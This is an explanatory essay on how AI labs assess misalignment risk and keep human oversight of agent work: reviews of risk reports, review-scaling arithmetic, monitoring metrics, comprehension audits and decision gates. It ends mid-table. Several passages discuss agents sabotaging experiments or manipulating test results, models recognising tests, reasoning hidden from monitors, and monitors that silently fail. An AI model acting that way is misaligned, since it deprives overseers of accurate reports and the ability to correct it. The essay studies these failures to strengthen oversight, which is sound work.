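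Combining the parts is also hard. In a deductive argument, true premises and valid steps guarantee a true conclusion, but a safety assessment consists of probabilities. Suppose a conclusion depends on four claims all being true, and a judge correctly gives each a 90% chance. If the claims are independent, the conclusion has a 66% chance of being true, but depending on how they are related, that chance could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The judge can therefore assess every claim correctly and still not know how likely the conclusion is. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing protocols have no satisfactory solution to this problem.

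Better human judgement would help somewhat. In the Delphi method, experts answer a question separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. This reduces the influence of the most senior expert, but it can't correct a false belief that all the experts share.

Labs could test how well these remedies work before depending on them. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team, with its own AI assistance, tries to find them. A lab that did this regularly would learn which kinds of error its assessments tend to miss, though it would learn less about errors that neither team could imagine.

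### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 is an assessment of this kind. It covers the models the company had by mid-July, including at least one it had not released. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

The report divides its argument into eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not noticed. Four kinds of evidence support this: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how Anthropic trained these particular models, and its alignment tests. Each alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

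Four moderately strong pieces of evidence can reasonably support a stronger conclusion, provided that they can fail separately. If each piece alone reduced the odds of misalignment to a third, four independent pieces would reduce them 81-fold, but four that repeated the same information would reduce them only threefold. Anthropic's evidence is probably somewhere in between. For instance, its confidence in earlier models must rest partly on tests much like the current ones, so a model's ability to recognise tests would weaken both that confidence and the current results.

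In October, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic included in the internal version of the report but withheld from the public one made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

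METR's reasons for agreeing matter because a lab and a reviewer can agree on the risk from one model for different reasons, then disagree about the next. Suppose the risk is the chance that a model is misaligned, times the chance that it is then capable of causing a catastrophe, times the chance that the safeguards fail. Using invented numbers, a lab that trusts its training and safeguards might estimate 2% × 50% × 10%, which is 0.1%. A reviewer who trusts neither, but considers the model too weak to do much, might estimate 20% × 1% × 50%, which is also 0.1%. If the next model is far more capable and both put the chance that it could cause a catastrophe at 50%, the lab's estimate stays at 0.1% while the reviewer's rises to 5%.

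Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal report, so it tested the company's reasoning more than the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

METR had agreed with an Anthropic conclusion for different reasons before. In February 2026, Anthropic reported a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. It relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR (2026) considered weak evidence because of the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed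 because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

Both conclusions may well have been correct, but a lab that reaches the right answer with inadequate evidence can't rely on the same method next time. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims about it are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence so other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

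Limited capability also stops being a reason to judge models safe as they improve. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied on it in part in October 2025, when Anthropic's best models were much weaker. A year later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

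## Measuring whether human review keeps up with AI output

As models become more capable, a lab can rely less on their limitations and depends more on its staff to catch mistakes, so it needs to measure whether its staff still catch them.

### What eight times the output does to review

Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a week into its shared code, and 2% of them, or 20, contain a serious flaw. Reviewers read every change in full and catch 70% of the flaws, so 6 escape. Agents then raise output eightfold, to 8,000 changes a week. Anthropic reported that its code per engineer rose by about that much between 2024 and 2026. At the same flaw rate, 160 changes are now flawed. If the reviewers can still read only 1,000 and pick them at random, they will on average see 20 of the flaws and catch 14, so 146 escape. That is about 24 times as many as before, because seven out of every eight changes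 go unread.

An automated reviewer helps, but not enough. Anthropic's would have caught roughly a third of past incident-causing bugs. If an automated reviewer removes a third of the flaws before people review the work, about 107 remain. People catch about 9 of those, and 97 escape.

| What the team does each week | Share of changes a person reviews | Flaws that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Reads all 1,000 changes | 100% | 6 |
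| Reads 1,000 of 8,000 changes, picked at random | 12.5% | 146 |
| Does the same after an automated reviewer removes a third of the flaws | 12.5% | 97 |
| Reads the riskiest 1,000 of 8,000, which contain half the flaws | 12.5% | 104 |
| Skims all 8,000 and catches 10% of the flaws | 100% | 144 |
| Hires eight times as many reviewers and reads all 8,000 | 100% | 48 |

Choosing what to read helps almost as much as the automated reviewer, and a team that used both would let about 69 flaws through. Skimming barely helps here, but a lab that tracked only the share of changes reviewed would score it at 100%.

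The example assumes that agents make serious mistakes as often as people do. To get back to 6 escaped flaws a week with the same reviewers and no automated help, the agents would need a flaw rate of about 0.08%, a 24th of the original.

It also assumes that the team merges changes nobody has read, but a team could make them wait for review instead. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That slows the company down, but a change does no harm while it waits. The danger is that a team with a deadline will clear the queue by approving changes faster, so a lab should track how long changes wait as well as how many get through. If the queue suddenly shortens and no reviewers have been added, the lab should find out why.

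### How much there would be to read

Code changes are only a small part of what agents write. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates what it would take to read everything, assuming 10,000 agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or roughly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through 600 million words a week, or a little under 100 million a day. The agents write about 10,000 times as much as these thousand people could read. If computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the number of agents grows with it, the ratio will pass a million within four years.

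The assumed speed is high for agents that work around the clock, because they often have to wait for experiments to finish. Lermen expects other agents to use the idle computing power. But even at a twentieth of that speed, the agents would write 500 times as much as the readers could cover.

Reviewers don't need to read everything an agent writes, just as they don't read everything a human colleague types. Most of an agent's output is trial and error, and a reviewer mainly needs the final code, the results and a record of what the agent tried. Lermen's figure therefore overstates how much people have to read, though it does give good reason to expect that they will depend on software to select or summarise the output. To fit the readers' time, the software would have to keep about one word in 10,000, which would still leave a report of more than 8,000 words on each agent's day. But the software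 would select what goes into the report, and if it left out twelve failed training runs, the reader wouldn't know they had happened. Lermen points out that alignment researchers don't yet know how to build a trustworthy automated overseer.

### Five measures to start with

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for automated AI research, five of which are most useful for tracking human review. They consider three of these the easiest to start with: a survey on AI's part in major decisions, a record of researchers' time, and a list of AI permissions. Counting incidents takes somewhat more work. Tracing defects that escaped review takes the most work, but it comes closest to measuring the oversight gap, which is how far the oversight that research gets falls short of what it needs.

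A lab can add the survey on major decisions to the sign-off it already requires before steps such as launching a large training run or deploying a model. The people responsible record whether an AI system generated the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged, and how they checked its work. At 20 decisions a month and ten minutes each, this takes less than four hours a month. The answers show where a wrong AI analysis could do the most damage. But people may play down AI's contribution to protect their reputations, and the survey doesn't measure whether the decision was good.

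A lab could compare the answers with records of the work. Anthropic has used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in coding sessions and attribute each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These shares count every decision equally, but one unnoticed choice about how to handle missing data can matter more than the whole plan.

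To measure researchers' time, Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses what is on a researcher's screen to sort their work into categories such as writing code, directing an agent or reviewing an agent's output. The lab has to build the software and persuade its staff to accept it, and the persuading may be harder. The total hours are also easy to misread, because output can grow faster than review time. If a team's review time rises from 100 to 150 hours a week while its output rises from 1,000 to 8,000 changes, the time per change falls from six minutes to just over one. The software also misses any thinking done away from the screen, and can't distinguish an hour of careful reading from an hour with a file open but unread.

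To measure defects, the lab takes a random sample of merged code, data analyses and logs from monitored training runs. It records how people reviewed each item, whether AI helped, and any flaw found later, with its severity and date of discovery. The reviewing time needed depends heavily on the sample size. In the example above, 1.8% of merged changes had a serious flaw after output grew, compared with 0.6% before. Suppose a second team rereads 100 merged changes, at half an hour each, and also catches 70% of flaws. Even at the higher rate, it has a 28% chance of finding none. With 1,000 changes, it would expect to find about 13 flaws at the higher rate and 4 at the lower, a clear difference, but the work would take 500 hours. A lab can reduce that time by sampling more heavily from the changes that could do the most harm.

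Recent work looks cleaner than it is because its flaws have had less time to surface. If people discover a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, and 146 flaws escape review in a given week, about 15 of them will be known after a month and about 105 after a year. A manager who compared last month's record with last year's might conclude that quality had improved sevenfold. The comparison is fair only if both counts stop at the same age, for example 90 days after merging. Chan and colleagues also warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, in which case AI work would appear to have fewer defects than it has. Experts may also disagree on what counts as a defect in a research paper.

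The incident count covers cases where an AI system tried to subvert the lab's real work, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating a test result. For each one, the lab should record how it noticed the incident and whether the agent seemed to be pursuing a goal or had only misunderstood an instruction. A rising count can be good news, because the lab may be catching a larger share of a smaller number of incidents. Suppose 50 incidents happen in one quarter, and a lab that monitors 40% of its agents' work detects half of the incidents in that portion, so it finds 10. In the next quarter only 40 happen, but the lab now monitors 80% of the work and detects three-quarters of the incidents there, so it finds 24.

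A count of zero alarms can mean that the monitor is off. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifier for biological risks never ran on the system that collected feedback from contractors. Anthropic disclosed this eleven-month gap in its August risk report. The system held 133 million conversations with about 50,000 people. A setting meant for internal tests had turned off both blocking and logging, so no alarms were raised. Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations with a Claude model, and people checked 62 that it flagged as high-risk. They found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. Anthropic could have caught the fault almost at once by sending a harmless test request through every monitored system each day and checking that the alarm went off.

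The last of the five measures is a list of what AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. A lab with well-run access controls already has most of this information. Tracking the list over time shows whether agents are being allowed to take more consequential actions, such as starting a training run or changing production code, without approval. But the list only describes the rules, and practice may differ. If the rules require a person to approve each training run, and the logs show that approval typically arrives eight seconds after the request, the lab should count that action as unsupervised.

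These measures are more informative together. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI playing a larger part in major decisions while defects in AI-generated work increase, which would be much more worrying than either trend alone. They concede that many of their metrics measure automation that has already happened, so a lab may notice a problem only after months of flawed work.

### Code review in open-source AI projects

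Frontier labs publish little about how carefully their staff review code, but open-source projects review code in public. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. Their unit of analysis was the pull request, a set of changes that someone asks a project to accept. The projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests per quarter. To treat old and new changes alike, the study counted only reviews and comments from each pull request's first eight weeks.

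By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of submitted changes had traces of AI use, such as a coding tool's signature. The true share is higher because many tools leave no trace. The typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.

Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but that gap disappears if projects with more core contributors get more weight, so it may only reflect which projects use AI openly.

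The clear exception is 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% by spring 2026. Among projects that were active throughout the study, the recent rate was about 40%. The study defined fleet operators by volume alone and did not examine what they submitted. If many of the changes were routine updates to version numbers, skipping review may have been reasonable.

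These accounts are few, but their share of all merged changes rose from 5% to 15%. Summed across all three groups, the study's monthly counts show that the overall review rate fell from 76% in early 2024 to 69% in the second quarter of 2026. In that last quarter, the fleet accounts produced 38% of the changes that nobody else reviewed. A lab that reported only the steady 80% for its ordinary changes would miss this decline, so it should also report the total rate and a separate rate for bulk and automated submissions.

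The study also counted reviewers' comments. In early 2024, they left about four per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of that level for changes with detected AI use and to 46% for other changes. Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests reviewers were paying less attention.

Longer changes explain much of the drop. The study's counts imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 without detected AI use, and to about 770 with it. Comments per reviewed change fell much less, from about 1.45 to 1.1 in both groups. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which reviewers have always skipped. Still, a careful reader should find more to question in a change twice as long, yet reviewers left fewer comments per change.

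A drop in review comments can have other innocent explanations. Agents make fewer of the spelling and formatting mistakes that used to attract comments, and automated reviewers may catch many of the rest before a person looks. An author may also have questioned the agent at length in a private session, which leaves no public comment. Conversely, a reviewer can leave ten remarks about variable names without understanding what the code does. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither falling nor stable measures prove how well people understand the work. They use the measures only to decide where to look, and propose comprehension audits, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work.

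Labs may also differ from these projects. Many open-source projects review code partly to protect themselves from contributors nobody knows, whereas a lab's engineers work with colleagues and can discuss a change in person. Labs also have more money for automated review. But they delegate far more to AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. If delegation is what reduces attention, the decline could be much steeper inside labs than in the open-source projects. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One researcher's habits don't establish a trend, but they are a reason for labs to publish the same figures for their own code.

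### Why fewer interventions can be good or bad news

One of the three measurements Anthropic introduced in September 2026 concerns its ability to oversee agents on its systems and intervene in what they do. The company plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these figures. OpenAI publishes how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. Bodkin and colleagues consider the intervention rate the closest either company comes to measuring staff understanding, but a person can intervene because a program crashed without having read any of the program.

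The number of blocked actions is also hard to interpret at this scale. If the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main platform each took one action a minute, they would take 43 million a day. A monitor that blocked only one action in 10,000 would still block more than 4,000 a day. To tell whether that was too many or too few, the lab would have to examine samples of both the blocked and the allowed actions. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning may also become less useful, because the UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

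The number of human interventions depends both on how often agents make mistakes and on how often people notice. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10% of its tasks and its supervisor notices half the time, so there are 5 interventions per 100 tasks. A year later, there are only 2.5. The agent may have improved and now goes wrong in 5% of tasks. Or the supervisor may be paying less attention and now notices only a quarter of the mistakes. In the first case, 2.5 mistakes per 100 tasks go unnoticed, and in the second, 7.5.

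The more requests people have to approve, the less attention they pay to each, as happened with users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It used to ask them for permission at each turn, and they approved about 93% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026). Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness.

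Experience seems to change how people supervise. A summary of an Anthropic study on the website of CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, says that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users also interrupted more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving each step, they stepped in when something went wrong. A lab would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether experienced users supervised more or less, depending on whether it measured only interruptions or only approvals.

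The same study found that 87% of an agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human oversight, compared with only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People understandably don't want to approve thousands of steps, but a long task also gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong unnoticed. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects that it is uncertain, but it won't ask about mistakes it makes confidently.

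A lab can investigate why interventions have fallen by planting known mistakes in agents' work and counting how many its reviewers catch. If the catch rate holds steady while interventions fall, the agents have probably improved. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted mistakes, their true catch rate for mistakes of that kind is probably between 56% and 81%. The lab must remove every planted mistake afterwards, and reviewers who expect a test may read more carefully than usual. Chan and colleagues propose a related test, in which a model is instructed to sabotage research in a closed environment and the lab measures how often its oversight systems detect the sabotage.

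Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how bad its measures would have to get before it limited its use of agents. A lab could set such a threshold in advance. For example, if a quarterly sample implied that more than 50 serious flaws were getting past review each week, then until the next sample the team would merge only changes that a person had read in full. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but without one a lab can watch its figures get worse for a year and not act.

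## Testing whether people understand the work they approve

A lab can know how many changes its staff approve, how long each review takes and how many planted mistakes they catch, and still not know whether anyone could explain last week's change to the training recipe.

### Why approval alone is weak evidence

An approval is evidence of quality only if the approver would have refused a bad change. Suppose 10% of changes are bad. A reviewer who understands them refuses 70% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones, so 3.4% of the changes this reviewer approves are bad. If a reviewer approves everything, 10% of the approved changes are bad, but the lab's records show a signature in both cases.

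Skilled people can gradually lose the ability to tell good from bad. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how this happens in industrial plants. Engineers install a computer because it controls the process better than a person can, then ask a person to check the computer. The operator gets little practice, so manual skill and knowledge of the plant fade. The paper mentions a concern that operators at the time were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would never acquire.

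Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. A traditional remedy is to make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge wrote that a person has "an impossible task" in checking a computer's decisions if engineers chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough.

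People who join an AI lab now may likewise never learn what today's senior researchers learned by writing training code themselves. But a plant operator may have only seconds or minutes to act, while a reviewer can spend a day on a training recipe. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, but reviewers lose this advantage if they hurry. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites early evidence that people working with coding agents mostly rely on quick, intuitive judgement.

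A whole team can stop understanding its own code without noticing. Willison (2026) quotes a coach of student programmers about a team that, by week seven or eight, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. This is one anecdote about students, and a lab has more experienced people, but it also has far more code.

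*Position* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a minimum level of understanding for anyone whose approval is supposed to count as oversight. It requires three abilities, and strength in one can't make up for a lack of another. Verification is finding an unsupported step or a contradiction in a fluent answer. Reconstruction is rebuilding the reasoning, with its assumptions and trade-offs, without an AI summary. Boundary awareness is recognising when evidence is missing and the work should stop. People don't have to be able to do the whole job by hand. An engineer can forget a programming language's syntax, for example, but has to know what the program assumes and how it could fail.

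People have to be tested on these abilities without AI help, because otherwise the test may measure the assistant's abilities instead. Lin and colleagues call it "empty oversight" when people below the minimum still approve the work but could no longer step in if something went wrong. They argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly at this point instead of weakening gradually. That is plausible for rare emergencies, since nobody notices the lost knowledge until someone needs it, but they offer no measurements and don't say where the minimum lies. It probably varies, since whether someone understands enough depends on the person, the thing to be understood and the purpose, according to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026). A lab therefore needs a way to judge whether particular people understand a particular piece of work.

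### The comprehension audit, step by step

Bodkin and colleagues, who also ran the study of code review in open-source projects, proposed such a procedure in October 2026. It resembles a doctoral oral exam, except that the examiners choose the topic and a failure can stop a release.

The auditors need about as much technical knowledge as the people they question. They should preferably come from outside the lab, though they could also come from a separate office within it. The lab trains them on its systems as it would a new engineer, gives them access to its code and documents, and rotates them so that each team regularly gets a new auditor.

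The auditors then choose a contribution, which is a piece of work that changes the lab's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a new dataset. They pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team producing far more code while its reviewers comment less. A single contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much AI did.

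Before telling the team about the audit, the auditors read the code, the experiment logs and the records of past decisions, and prepare their questions. If they find good evidence of understanding, or little risk, they can write a short report and skip the meeting, unless they picked the work at random. Otherwise they call the meeting at short notice, so that the team doesn't have time to learn what it should already know. Bodkin and colleagues don't say how many days' notice to give. If the deadline passes without a meeting, the lab applies the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting takes place.

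The meeting might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors may use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must mention anything they learned only after finishing the work, because the auditors want to know what they understood at the time. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person in the room must be able to answer questions. The auditors ask follow-up questions, repeat answers back to check they understood them, and allow for nerves or limited fluency.

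The contributors need a deep understanding of the design, the code's behaviour and the process they followed, including why they made important changes. Good familiarity with the findings and the analysis of results is enough. The auditors expect only a limited understanding of the model's inner workings, so the contributors don't have to explain the root causes of its behaviour.

The auditors then give one of three grades:

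| Grade | When the auditors give it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone could answer adequately on every aspect, perhaps with small gaps | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | There is a gap in a part that isn't critical, or a colleague who knew the answer has recently left | A manager has to close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check |
| Failure | There is one critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important part | The lab pauses every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap |

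An executive is responsible for correcting a failure. If a unit fails repeatedly or on a critical system, it loses its authority to release anything, and the lab must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards.

The contributors can ask for corrections to a draft of the report and then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't give the team extra time to study. Any restrictions stay in force in the meantime.

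### An invented audit of a training recipe

Three engineers want to raise the share of AI-written mathematics text in the last fifth of pretraining from 10% to 25%. Agents generated the text, wrote most of the code and ran 60 small trials. The score on a mathematics test rose from 61% to 64%, the automated checks passed and a colleague approved the change. The auditors pick the change at random.

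| Question | Answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Why add the text only at the end? | Adding it earlier made the model's writing worse in 9 of 12 trials. The team's notes from that week agree. | Deep understanding of the design |
| What did the comparison hold constant? | Model size, training length and learning rate. An engineer opens both configuration files to show this. | Deep understanding of the process |
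| How did you keep the test questions out of the new text? | A filter removes any document that contains a test question, even a reworded one. | The auditors ask to see the code |
| Where does the filter catch rewording? | It doesn't. It removes only documents that share 13 consecutive words with a question. Nobody knows how many reworded questions got through. | Critical gap in understanding of the code |
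| Why did scores on legal questions rise too? | The team doesn't know, but saw the same rise with three random seeds. | Sufficient, since nobody has to explain this |

The team fails because it was wrong about the filter, the one piece of code meant to keep reworded test questions out of the training data. If the model saw such questions, the three-point gain might not be real. The lab can't release any model trained with the new recipe, or use one internally, until the engineers have repaired the filter, repeated the comparison and explained both to the auditors.

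If an engineer had said, "The filter misses reworded questions. We knew that, but we had no time to build a better one," the team might have passed, though the result would have been just as doubtful. In a fictional example by Bodkin and colleagues, an engineer sets aside an odd test result, admits under questioning to having no good justification, and still passes. They treat this as poor scientific judgement, which calls for advice, and would fail only people who don't understand what they did. This gives staff less reason to hide mistakes, but work can pass the audit and still be wrong, so the lab still needs its ordinary reviews.

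### How many audits a lab needs

Suppose a share *p* of the lab's contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen one passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the lab wants this chance to be at least *c*, it needs (1 − *p*)^*n* to be no more than 1 − *c*. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number:

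*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

For a 99% chance of detecting a failure when a quarter of contributions would fail, the lab needs ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 = −4.6052 / −0.28768, or about 16.01 audits, which rounds up to 17. When only 5% would fail, it needs −4.6052 / −0.051293, or about 89.8, which rounds up to 90.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
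|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

The formula assumes the auditors choose at random from all the lab's work. If they follow warning signs instead, they will probably find a failure sooner, but they can't use the formula or treat the failure rate they find as typical of the lab. Bodkin and colleagues recommend using both methods and reporting the results separately.

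It also assumes that the audits are independent. A lab might have four equally productive teams, one of which understands none of its work while the other three understand all of theirs. Seventeen audits spread at random across the teams have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If the auditors pick one team at random and hold all 17 audits there, the chance is only 25%. Auditors who miss some failures also need a larger sample. If they recognise only 70% of failures, they will find failures at a rate of 17.5% when the true rate is 25%, and the lab will need 24 audits for the same 99% chance.

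One failure doesn't show how common failures are. Even if only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits would have a 58% chance of finding at least one failure. If exactly one of the 17 fails, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from well under 1% to about 29%. A lab should treat the first failure as a reason to investigate further.

For a pilot of 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues budget about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours per audit. At that rate, 90 audits in a quarter would need about eight full-time auditors. The staff they question would spend much less time, about six person-hours per meeting if four people attend.

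### Objections and replies

Bodkin and colleagues argue that it is fair to examine engineers on neural networks, even though nobody fully understands them. They say the audit tests only what people running their own research have always needed to know, such as the design and what the code does. That makes the audit fair, but it leaves a large gap, because whether a new model is honest depends heavily on what happens inside it, and the auditors expect only a limited understanding of that.

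Staff might cram for the meeting. The short notice, the follow-up questions and the ban on AI answers make this harder, and the auditors can compare what people say with records from when the work was done. An engineer with a good AI tutor could probably still learn a small change in an evening. The team would then understand that change by the meeting, but the lab would overestimate how well its staff understand the other work they approve.

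The auditors' independence is harder to protect. An outside firm may depend on the lab for income or access, and an internal auditor may be pressured to let a release go ahead. Bodkin and colleagues say audits should ideally be mandatory, with the lab unable to choose its auditor and a separate board supervising the auditors' work. They concede that auditors may not be free to report failures, because there are few frontier labs and access is mostly voluntary.

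Auditors can also lose track of the material. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR's investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts to review and spent roughly $400,000 on AI tools they couldn't fully trust, according to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026). Comprehension auditors may use AI to prepare, but they have to conduct the meeting from their own understanding, so they too could fail to understand a very large contribution.

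Individuals may also be blamed for systems they had no real chance to understand. The proposal makes responsibility collective, requires a manager or executive to fix the problem, and doesn't let the result count against anyone in a performance review. Lin and colleagues go further and argue that if a job makes it impossible to check the work, responsibility should move to whoever designed the job. These are good rules, but colleagues will still know whose change delayed the release.

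Competition may be the most serious obstacle, because rivals can keep working while a lab repairs a failure. If a failed audit stops a training run on 10,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, every day of delay wastes $720,000. Bodkin and colleagues reply that a lab's leaders also have an interest in understanding their own systems, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither promise includes tests of what staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues consider a legal requirement for all competing labs the strongest protection, which suggests that they don't expect voluntary audits to survive much competitive pressure.

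### The comparison with nuclear operators

Nuclear power already has similar compulsory tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who work a reactor's controls. The NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* requires them to pass a written examination on subjects from reactor theory to emergency procedures, and an operating test that includes a walk through the plant and normally a session on a simulator. They take another written examination at least every two years and an operating test every year. If they fail, the NRC can require more training before they return to their duties.

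These examiners have an easier job than a lab's auditors would, because engineers understand reactors well enough to write questions with known answers, and a simulator can reproduce a loss of coolant. Plants also change slowly, so last year's knowledge is still useful. A lab may replace its training code within months, which is a reason to question people about a particular piece of work instead of giving them a general licence. An operator who fails may have to stop work while qualified colleagues run the plant, whereas a failed comprehension audit stops the release and has no consequences for the individuals.

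Labs could copy the NRC's rule on practice. To keep a power reactor licence active, an operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before working alone again. This addresses Bainbridge's concern about fading skills. A lab could require anyone who approves training changes to spend 56 hours a quarter writing and debugging training code without AI. That is about a tenth of their working time, a real loss for a lab in a hurry. It is unknown whether this would be enough to preserve the relevant skills.

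The nuclear system isn't fully independent of the companies either. A power plant may prepare and grade its own written exams, but the NRC has to approve them and can choose to prepare and grade them itself. A lab's internal auditors have no comparable outside oversight unless a government or an accrediting body provides it.

### No known trial at a frontier lab

No frontier lab has reported trying a comprehension audit. The nearest project is a pilot at OpenAI, which Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people from Apollo, which tests AI models for scheming, will work inside OpenAI for four months. Their four research questions are about the models, such as whether training encourages a model to subvert human control, rather than about what OpenAI's staff understand.

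Apollo is one of four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Comprehension auditors would need close to that level of access so that they could read a team's code and decision records before questioning its members.

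The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose would last three months and have no power to stop work. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and the rubric would count as clear enough if they agreed on at least 90% of the ratings. But two auditors can agree and both be wrong. If they found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the auditors had missed the gaps. A lab could test the auditors by secretly including a few volunteers who had read only an agent's summary of the work they were presenting, and checking whether the auditors failed them.

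## Deciding which development decisions need human approval

People can't approve everything that 30,000 agents do, even if they understand the work well. A lab therefore has to choose a small number of decision gates, which are points where work stops until named people approve the next step based on stated evidence.

### Choosing where to put a gate

Whether a development decision needs human approval depends on the stakes, how much of the decision the lab could undo, and how well anyone can check the evidence.

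Suppose 2% of proposals are bad and a reviewer stops half of those. For small experiments that waste at most $2,000 each, requiring approval saves an average of at most $20 per proposal, which is less than the reviewer's time costs. For a $100 million training run, the same review saves an average of $1 million, not counting any harm a badly trained model might do.

It is easy to overestimate how reversible a decision is. A lab might be able to switch its agents back to an older model within an hour. But if the new model's agents merged 8,000 changes a week and someone finds a problem after four weeks, the lab would have to recheck 32,000 changes, along with every conclusion other teams drew from them.

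Software can decide whether a development step goes ahead if a fixed test can settle the question. When the evidence is hard to judge, people have to decide, but their approval is also less reliable. The lab should then make the step smaller or easier to undo, as well as requiring human approval.

### Six decisions that may need a gate

| Decision | What is hard to undo | What is hard to check | When to ask |
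|---|---|---|---|
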